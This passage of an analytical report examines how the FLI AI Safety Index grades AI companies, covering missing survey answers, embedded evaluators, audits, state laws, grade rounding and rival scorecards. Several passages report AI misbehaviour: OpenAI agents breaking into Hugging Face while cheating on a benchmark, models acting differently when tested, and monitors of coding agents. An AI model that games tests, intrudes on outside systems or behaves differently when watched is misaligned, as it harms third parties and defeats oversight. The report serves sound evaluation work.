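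FLI's reviewers may do better than the laboratory players, since they are experts who already know a lot about these companies. But they get very little feedback. In a game, the experimenter can show a receiver the hidden number after every round. Reviewers may never find out why Meta left a question blank, so they have little chance to learn whether a generous guess was right.

People who see only the letter grade in a news story don't know which answers were missing. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. FLI does some of this. Its main results table has a row showing which companies answered the survey, though a company that skips half the questions still counts as having answered. The full survey shows which questions each company skipped.

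### What to do with a blank

How a scorecard handles missing answers can change a company's grade. For example, a hypothetical company that scores 3, 3 and 2 on three indicators and doesn't answer a fourth would average about 2.67 if the scorecard leaves out the missing answer, but 2 if it counts the answer as zero.

| Treatment of the blank | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | (3 + 3 + 2 + 0) ÷ 4 | 2.0 |
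| Drop it | (3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 3 | 2.67 |
| Fill it with a peer average of 1.5 | (3 + 3 + 2 + 1.5) ÷ 4 | 2.38 |

On FLI's scale the first result is a C and the other two are C+, with 2.67 only just short of a B-.

Leaving unanswered questions out of the average is the easiest method to abuse. If the company's honest answer would have scored 1, giving it would lower the average to 2.25, so the company gains 0.42 points by not answering. Any company could raise its grade by skipping the questions on which it would score below its own average.

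Filling the blank with a peer average assumes that silent companies resemble the ones that answered, and it can be less accurate than scoring the blank as zero. In the earlier example with a disclosure cost of 10, companies that disclose have an average quality of 60 and those that stay silent average 10. Giving silent companies the peer average would overrate them by 50 points on average, while giving them zero would underrate them by 10.

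FLI lets its reviewers decide how to grade companies with little evidence, and in July 2026 they disagreed. On Governance & Accountability, some found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at these companies. FLI considered the lack of reports neither evidence of good accountability nor a documented failure. That seems right, since a company where staff are too frightened to speak would also have few reported incidents.

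All three companies got an F in the domain anyway. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, even though reviewers cited documented retaliation there against someone who reported a sexual assault. The gap is small and the domain covers other things, but the grades suggest that a lack of evidence can hurt a company at least as much as evidence of bad behaviour.

### Whether to penalise silence

The best argument for penalizing missing answers is that companies otherwise have a reason to skip questions when the honest answer is unflattering. OpenAI admitted that outside testing finished only after broad internal use, and it received criticism and a recommendation from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The companies that skipped the question got no such recommendation. FLI described OpenAI as the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, although the printed survey shows that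 a second company said its tests came first.

There is also a case for putting the burden of proof on the companies, because they know what they have tested and FLI doesn't. It is reasonable to expect a company that admits it is building something that could be dangerous to show that it is taking care.

The case against penalizing a blank answer is strongest when the blank has an innocent explanation. FLI tells companies they may skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer, so giving them a zero for skipping one would be unfair. Some blanks result from the form's design. Because Z.ai reported no external testing, the form skipped the follow-up questions about how long testers had and what they could publish. State regulation also gives Chinese companies less reason to volunteer information.

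Reviewers can also penalize a company more than once for the same silence. They are supposed to grade disclosure in the Information Sharing domain, where FLI's scale reserves an F for companies that withhold or distort safety information or mislead the public. In Risk Assessment, silence is only indirect evidence about how well a company tests its models, so a reviewer who gives a zero for it in both domains is partly grading openness twice.

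Some penalty for leaving a question blank seems justified when the question clearly applied to the company and the answer would have been easy and safe to publish. A blank should score slightly lower than the worst honest answer, because if both score zero, a company gains nothing by admitting that it has no policy.

But a penalty for silence also makes lying more attractive. Suppose the invented company has nothing to report on the fourth indicator but could falsely claim a practice worth 3 points, which would bring its average to 2.75. Compared with staying silent, lying would raise its average by only 0.08 points if the scorecard leaves out blanks, but by 0.75 points if blanks count as zero. A scorecard that penalizes missing answers more heavily therefore has to check the answers it receives more carefully.

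## Ways to check what companies say

Unchecked answers are weak evidence, but graders can check them in several ways, from asking for a link to relying on investigators who work inside the company. The stronger checks cover things that outsiders can't normally see, such as an unreleased model or an internal log. But few people see that evidence, so everyone else has to trust whoever did the checking.

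### Asking for a public document

The easiest check is to give credit for an answer only if the company links to a public document that supports it, so that anyone can compare the two. In 2024, for example, Zhipu AI said in its survey response that it used watermarks, which identify content as AI-generated. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that the company didn't seem to document this on its website. Under this rule, Zhipu AI would have received no credit for that answer until it published a description of its watermarks. Researchers could then have compared the description with what the company's models produce.

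Readers can use a company's published policy to check whether its answers describe the policy accurately, but not whether the company follows it. In July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for a safety framework that includes commitments to third-party audits. Readers can find those commitments in the framework, but they need other evidence to learn whether the audits took place and what the auditors were allowed to see.

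Companies can also rewrite a web page after the grades come out. FLI's grading sheets link to the original sources, but a reader who follows a link may not see the version that was graded. Saving a dated copy of each source would solve this with almost no effort.

### Corrections from companies and readers

Graders make mistakes too, and the company is often the first to notice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lets companies contest draft scores. The first edition of FLI's Index had an appendix of company responses, but its method did not let companies respond to draft grades.

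The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has corrected its published record at least once. In its December 2024 report, FLI wrote that "Meta and Meta" offset their carbon footprints. It changed this to "Anthropic and Meta" in a revised version from May 2025, giving Anthropic the credit it had been denied by the error. The grades in the main table are the same in both versions. However, the revised report's cover is still dated 11 December 2024, so two people could quote different sentences from what looks like the same document. A dated list of corrections would prevent this confusion.

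The July 2026 report also needs such a list. FLI printed the Google DeepMind comment under OpenAI's name. It also refers to "eight companies" in one place and then names nine, but that error is harmless.

FLI could send each company its grading sheet a week before the reviewers see it, accept only factual corrections backed by evidence, and publish those corrections. A week would have been a long delay in 2024, when FLI published two weeks after its evidence cut-off, but less so in 2026, when it took at least four weeks. Other readers should be able to send corrections too, since they may catch mistakes that favour the company.

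### What employees know

Employees can tell a grader whether a company follows its own rules. Meta, for example, told FLI that all its staff can read its unpublished whistleblowing policy. A few Meta employees could confirm or refute that in minutes. Interviews can also reveal problems a grader wouldn't have thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

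Employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If many employees feel that way, a grader can conclude very little from a lack of complaints.

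Employees who speak out may not be typical. Someone who left angry has more reason to talk than someone with valuable shares in the company. One person's account is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is a weak basis for a grade unless a document or a second person with direct knowledge supports it.

### Evaluators who see private material

An external evaluator can examine things that a company won't publish. Until recently, this usually meant testing the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And some models can tell when someone is testing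 them, so they may behave differently in a test than they do elsewhere.

Apollo's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. Apollo has an interest here, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company. Its argument still seems right, because people who test only a finished model can't learn from those tests what an unfinished one did months before.

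Access is also of limited use without enough time and people. Two METR staff members investigated the Hugging Face incident with a researcher from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and later got four more. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A scorecard that recorded only that an independent review had taken place would leave out these limitations.

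The evaluator's contract may also restrict what it can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. To explain a risk, an evaluator may need to disclose the information that the company most wants to protect. For instance, a model may have learned to cheat because of how the company rewarded it in training, and the details of those rewards may be a trade secret.

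Readers can't judge text that has been redacted, so the evaluator should at least say whether the redaction mattered. METR did this when it said that OpenAI's review of its pre-release results had not changed its conclusions. Readers learn less from such a statement than they would from the missing text, but METR risks its reputation if the statement is false.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

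In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same promise. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems sensible, because Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic.

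The companies and evaluators then negotiated over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it has previously worked with control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text.

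On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also names SecureBio as an evaluator alongside Accenture and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

OpenAI named four evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of Apollo's team. The table combines these details with the limits that the evaluators and journalists have reported.

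| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers (six people, four months) | OpenAI can withhold material for security or trade-secret reasons |
| Goodfire | How models behave during training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
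| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests (six weeks) | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. From early December, staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access.

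OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it can say publicly whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it from the report, but the public and FLI's reviewers would not.

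Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

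Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of partners but concluded that they fall short of Altman's promise. That conclusion is fair. Mother Jones is harsher, though its parent company is suing OpenAI. The pilots could give scorecards much better evidence than survey answers do, if graders read the terms of the agreements as carefully as the findings.

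### Audits of what a company does

An audit compares a company's claims with its records. In the survey, for example, OpenAI said that another model monitors its internal coding agents and reads their full conversations. An auditor could sample those conversations from the company's logs and look for any the monitor missed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly.

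Audits vary widely in how much they can catch. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Transluce's six-week pilot looks much closer to the lowest level than the highest.

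An audit doesn't have to cover everything to keep a company honest. In the earlier example, a company that would gain 10 points from a lie and lose 100 if caught stays honest when the chance of detection is above 10%. Suppose that a survey has 35 questions, and that an auditor picks 7 of them at random and would spot a false answer nine times out of ten. The chance of catching any particular lie is then:

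(7 ÷ 35) × 0.9 = 0.18

When a false answer has an 18% chance of being detected, lying no longer benefits the company. But the chance is 18% only if the company doesn't know which seven questions the auditor will choose. If the company negotiates the list beforehand, the chance of detection is 90% for those seven answers and close to zero for the other 28.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) confirms the date but presents it as something the companies agreed to. The companies also said they would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance.

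The deadline comes from an accord that six companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were at the December meeting. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which FLI also grades, were not. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, so the next scorecard should record whether each company has an auditor, what the auditor has examined and what it may publish.

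### Laws against false statements

A state can fine a company for a false statement, which no scorecard can do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

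This ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it probably covers some answers to FLI's survey. Google DeepMind's statement to FLI that it had "fully implemented" its safety framework is the kind of claim the law covers, but an answer about an evaluator's fee might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. A fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them for false statements, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups Illinois with California and New York as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois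 law is SB 315.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, which helps graders. It doesn't require an outside audit, and it leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. Three federal proposals would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. None is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

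In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and FLI counts signing it as an indicator. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to report on those models' risks to the European Commission's AI Office. A grader can easily find out who signed but may not learn what they reported, since the reports go to a regulator.

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company wouldn't volunteer. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Graders should treat such claims as allegations until a court has tested them. Court cases also often make internal documents public, and graders could then compare those documents with the company's earlier answers.

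### Costs and objections

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit outsiders' access. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Each person given access to a company's systems is also another person a thief could trick or bribe, and the companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. One remedy under discussion, Reuters reports, is to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect secrets, but it would make a private conversation with a nervous employee almost impossible. Another is to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would be a burden in a field with so few evaluators, and METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would presumably need separate teams.

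Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. Refusing payment, as Transluce does for its pilot, removes that incentive, but then someone else has to pay the auditors' salaries. Donations may not be enough if every large developer needs a permanent team of auditors. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and have someone else choose the auditor, so that no company could punish a critical auditor by hiring another.

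Even an unpaid evaluator can lose access after a critical report. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while negotiating access for the second assessment. Its promise to publish refused requests gives it some protection, since OpenAI would look bad if it shut out a critic. A contract covering several assessments would give it more. A law like the SAFE AI Act would largely remove the problem, because government evaluators wouldn't need an invitation.

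### Labelling each item

A scorecard can't wait for every company to accept an audit, but it can tell readers how well someone has checked each item. FLI already marks information that comes from the company. It could extend this to a short label on every item in the grading sheets, as with these three from the July 2026 Index:

| Item | Evidence | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai ran a live emergency drill in the past year | Z.ai's survey answer | Company's word only |
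| OpenAI has a public whistleblowing policy | The policy itself | Public document |
| A model's score on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark | Results of a test that Stanford researchers designed | Outside test |

A fourth label, "Confirmed from private evidence", would suit findings from auditors and embedded evaluators. It should come with a note on the terms of the review, such as "six days on site" or "company could redact". Without the note, a brief visit would look as thorough as a year's work.

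The label has to apply to a specific claim. "Public document" is right for the claim that OpenAI has a whistleblowing policy, but wrong for the claim that OpenAI protects whistleblowers, because nobody can confirm that by reading the policy. A label also shouldn't count as a grade. If an auditor confirmed that a company's monitoring had failed for a month, that item would have the strongest label on the sheet while describing one of the company's worst failures.

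## How reviewers turn the evidence into grades

A label can show how well someone has checked an item, but the reviewer still has to decide how much the item should affect the grade. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) left that decision to its seven reviewers. They graded only the domains they knew well, so some domains had fewer than seven graders. Reviewers could justify a grade in a comment, but FLI didn't require it.

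The grading sheets include written standards for the letters A to F, and reviewers could add a plus or minus. In Risk Assessment, a C means "Partial assessments; uneven validity or elicitation; little external input; serious harms mostly controlled." Elicitation is testers' work to draw out a model's full capabilities. An A requires state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and an F means the company has no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get the same grade.

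Each standard covers several practices, and a company may not fit any of them. Suppose a company runs excellent tests but lets no outsider review them. The standard for a B mentions limited external review, and the standard for a D mentions none, so the reviewer has to decide whether the tests make up for the missing review. FLI also lets reviewers weight the indicators as they like, so one may give bug bounties little weight while another counts them as heavily as outside testing.

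### From letters to numbers and back

FLI converts each letter into a number on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain. If three reviewers gave a company a C, a C+ and a B-, for example, its score for that domain would be:

(2.0 + 2.3 + 2.7) ÷ 3 = 2.33

FLI then averages the six domain scores into an overall score and converts it back into a letter. It doesn't say how it grades a score that falls between two letter values, but all nine published scores are consistent with rounding down to the lower letter. The last column below shows what the grades would be if FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead.

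| Company | Overall score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would get a grade one step higher, and only Mistral would fail. That FLI rounds down is an inference from the figures, but the domain grades support it. Z.ai's six letters average only 0.57, far below its published score of 0.88. Rounding domain scores to the nearest letter could have lowered that average by at most 0.25 points, so the unrounded average could be no higher than 0.82, which is still too low. Rounding down can lower the average more, because an F then covers every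 score below 0.7.

Rounding down is a good convention, but FLI should state it. Some commercial raters state their conventions. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) describes how MSCI, which rates companies and funds for investors, assigns a fixed interval to each letter grade for funds. The top grade, for instance, starts at 8.571 on a ten-point scale.

The rule matters most for OpenAI, whose score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. FLI's results table therefore shows a C and a downward arrow. OpenAI now has the same grade as Google DeepMind, which scored 0.27 points lower, and a lower grade than in December, when it scored 0.03 points higher. The text just above the table still gives OpenAI a C+, probably because someone forgot to change it.

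Letter grades also hide differences between companies within a domain. FLI says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but the table gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+. FLI must have the unrounded domain scores. Publishing them would let readers check its arithmetic without exposing any reviewer's grades.

### Six domains with equal weight

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each one in Governance & Accountability makes up about 4.2% of a company's score, and each one in Information Sharing about 1.7%. A company's legal structure then counts two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models.

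The order of the top four companies doesn't depend on this choice. With any one domain removed, Anthropic still comes first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lower down, removing a single domain may change the order. xAI failed Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. Averaging the letter grades for the other five domains gives xAI about 0.54, Alibaba Cloud 0.48 and Z.ai 0.34, so xAI would move from below both Chinese companies to above them.

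That result is only indicative because the letters are rounded, but the overall scores allow a better check. xAI's overall score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. Its F in Current Harms could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7, so its other five domains average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. These ranges overlap, so xAI might or might not move ahead. Either way, the order of fifth, sixth and seventh place means little.

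Including Existential Safety lowers the best grades. Without it, Anthropic would score at least 2.84 and get a B-, and OpenAI would get a C+. FLI notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject, and it includes the domain because it considers planning for extreme risks a pressing need. Readers who think AI could cause human extinction may find a sixth of the grade far too small a weight for the domain, while those who think the danger is remote may see it as a penalty for not sharing FLI's worries.

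### How far the reviewers agree

FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose five people grade a company in one domain. The average is 2.3 if all five give it a C+, but also if two give it a B+, one a C+ and two a D+. In the second case, a different choice of reviewers could easily have produced a B or a D.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which shows how much an average would typically vary if different people from the same pool had done the grading:

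*standard error* = *typical spread of the grades* ÷ √(*number of grades*)

FLI doesn't publish how much its reviewers' grades vary. If their standard deviation were half a grade point, and five reviewers graded each of the six domains independently, the standard error of a company's overall score would be 0.5 ÷ √30, or about 0.09. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 is about a third of that. The actual standard error could be higher, because a reviewer who is strict in one domain is probably strict in others too.

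However, most reviewers graded both editions, and a reviewer who is equally strict both times doesn't affect the change in grades. To separate a change at OpenAI from a change in the panel, one would need to compare each returning reviewer's two sets of grades.

The panel shrank from eight people to seven. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined it, so two others must have left. If all seven reviewers grade every domain and a new reviewer grades a full letter lower than their predecessor, every company's score falls by 0.14 points, nearly five times OpenAI's drop.

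A small shift in reviewers' opinions would also have been enough to lower OpenAI's score. If seven reviewers graded every domain, OpenAI would receive 42 grades. Lowering four of them by one step, such as from a B to a B-, would reduce its overall score by about 0.03. With fewer reviewers, fewer grades would have to change. It is therefore safer to say that OpenAI's score stayed about the same than that its safety practices got worse.

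### Expert judgement or fixed weights

The main argument for letting reviewers choose their own weights is that nobody can foresee which facts will matter. A company might do well on most of a checklist but have one failure serious enough to outweigh the rest. FLI says its approach lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical. Fixed weights would also let companies see which easy improvements earn the most points.

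The drawback is that reviewers may apply a standard to one company and not to another. In July 2026, FLI added an indicator on military use of AI. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military work and that xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence partnerships. But according to FLI, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements". FLI describes Anthropic as an early mover in national security work, and reviewers also cited its reported link to a strike on a school. Those may be good reasons to judge Anthropic more harshly, but they don't explain why military work apparently didn't come up for xAI, which has promised to deploy military AI "without ideological constraints".

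FLI acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. It could reduce this tension by asking reviewers to write down their weights before they see the evidence and to explain any later departure from them. Reviewers would keep their discretion, and FLI could recalculate the grades with each reviewer's weights to see whether the ranking changed.

There are also good reasons to keep each reviewer's grades confidential. Reviewers work in a small field where AI companies fund research, hire students and decide who gets access to models. If their grades were public, a professor who gave a company an F could suffer professionally, and one who hoped for a job there might be tempted to give it a B to win favour.

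FLI could protect its reviewers' identities and still publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grades for each domain. Readers could then tell whether a domain's average grade reflected agreement or serious disagreement. The range might identify someone if only two people graded a domain, so FLI could withhold it in such cases.

### Independence of the panel and the publisher

FLI picks the reviewers itself. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it doesn't define a conflict. Some of the biographies it prints describe work that might count as one. Trager regularly advises industry leaders as well as governments. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator in the Index is how companies engage with proposed safety laws. FLI doesn't report who graded which domain, so readers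 can't tell whether Revanur graded the domain containing that indicator.

None of this shows bias. Most people who know enough to grade these companies will have advised someone or taken a public position, and a panel without opinions on AI safety would probably know little about it. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and says it tries to vary their expertise and location. It could also publish a short declaration of each reviewer's research funding, advisory roles and shares, as scientific journals do for their authors.

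FLI's own campaigning is harder to separate from the Index. As a safeguard, only the reviewers set the grades, but FLI chooses the reviewers, selects the evidence and writes the report, including the summary of what the reviewers thought.

That summary sometimes makes a harsh view sound more widely shared than the detailed findings do. In the section on safety frameworks, FLI reports that "one reviewer" judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". FLI attributes the same phrase to "reviewers" in the key findings and calls it "the panel's assessment" in the conclusion. Similarly, one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". In the key findings, FLI omits "sensible" and writes that "panelists" judged the efforts of four companies "entirely inadequate". Other reviewers may have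 agreed without FLI quoting them, but readers can't check whether they did.

Money can also affect a rater's independence. Credit rating agencies, like paid auditors, depend on fees from the companies they assess. A non-profit can avoid that problem, but it depends on donors, who may have their own views or investments. In the paragraph about itself at the front of the July 2026 report, FLI calls itself an independent non-profit and doesn't mention its donors. A scorecard publisher that asks companies to be open about their ties to evaluators should say who funds the scorecard and whether any donor has a stake in a company it grades.

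### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Some scorecards replace letter grades with narrower judgements that anyone can check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the American government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models for dangers and protecting model weights. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text.

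Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for an indicator if they found public documents from the company showing that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. They didn't use news reports, leaks or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Each indicator counted equally. They published each company's final score on every indicator, with a justification and the sources.

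OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed about a year after the others. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Companies earned about 53% of the available points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. They blame much of the disagreement on vague promises, such as to "advance privacy", because it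 is hard to say exactly what a company must do to keep them.

This record of disagreement is still more than FLI provides, and publishing the details helps readers catch mistakes. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, but the results section gives 22.9%. The study's other figures show that the abstract is right. Eleven companies scored zero on the three indicators for this commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two out of three, and the remaining two companies scored lower, so at most one each. The total is therefore at most 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%.

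Strict rules can produce misleading scores. Watermarking of images and audio had the highest average of any commitment, at 92.2%. But half the companies didn't make models that produce images or audio, and many of them got full marks because the commitment didn't apply to them. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 83.9%. An expert reviewer would have seen that companies don't deserve credit for a commitment that doesn't apply to them.

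### Percentages for safety frameworks

SaferAI's method leaves more room for judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

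A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion with few details, and 75% means it addresses the criterion thoroughly with minor gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Each criterion has a fixed, published weight within one of four areas, and the areas count equally.

The scores were low. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Emirati company G42 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, which came last, 8%. The researchers calculated that a framework matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

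Anthropic's narrow lead depends on weighting every area equally. It beat OpenAI by 49% to 35% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who oversees them. Without that area, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Readers can see this at once because the weights are fixed, but fixed weights can still be wrong.

| | The Index, July 2026 | White House study | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
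| Scores for each company | One letter per domain from each reviewer | 30 yes-or-no scores | 65 percentages |
| Weights | Each reviewer's own, then equal for domains | Equal for indicators | Fixed for criteria, then equal for areas |
| Published reasons | Selected comments | Justification and sources for every score | Quotes and reasoning for every score |
| Agreement between scorers | Not published | 75.6% before discussion | Not measured |

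SaferAI has no agreement rate because only one person initially scored each area. One researcher scored three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Reviewers who have seen a score are likely to be influenced by it, so this process probably catches clear errors better than differences of opinion.

Stelling and colleagues also graded companies on the commitments in their frameworks, whether or not the companies kept them. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. They measured whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could get credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

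SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it helped G42 write its framework and then ranked that framework third. It disclosed the conflict in a footnote. Readers who suspect favouritism can use the published quotes and reasoning to compare G42's scores with the text, which they can't do for a confidential grade.

### What disagreement among financial ratings suggests

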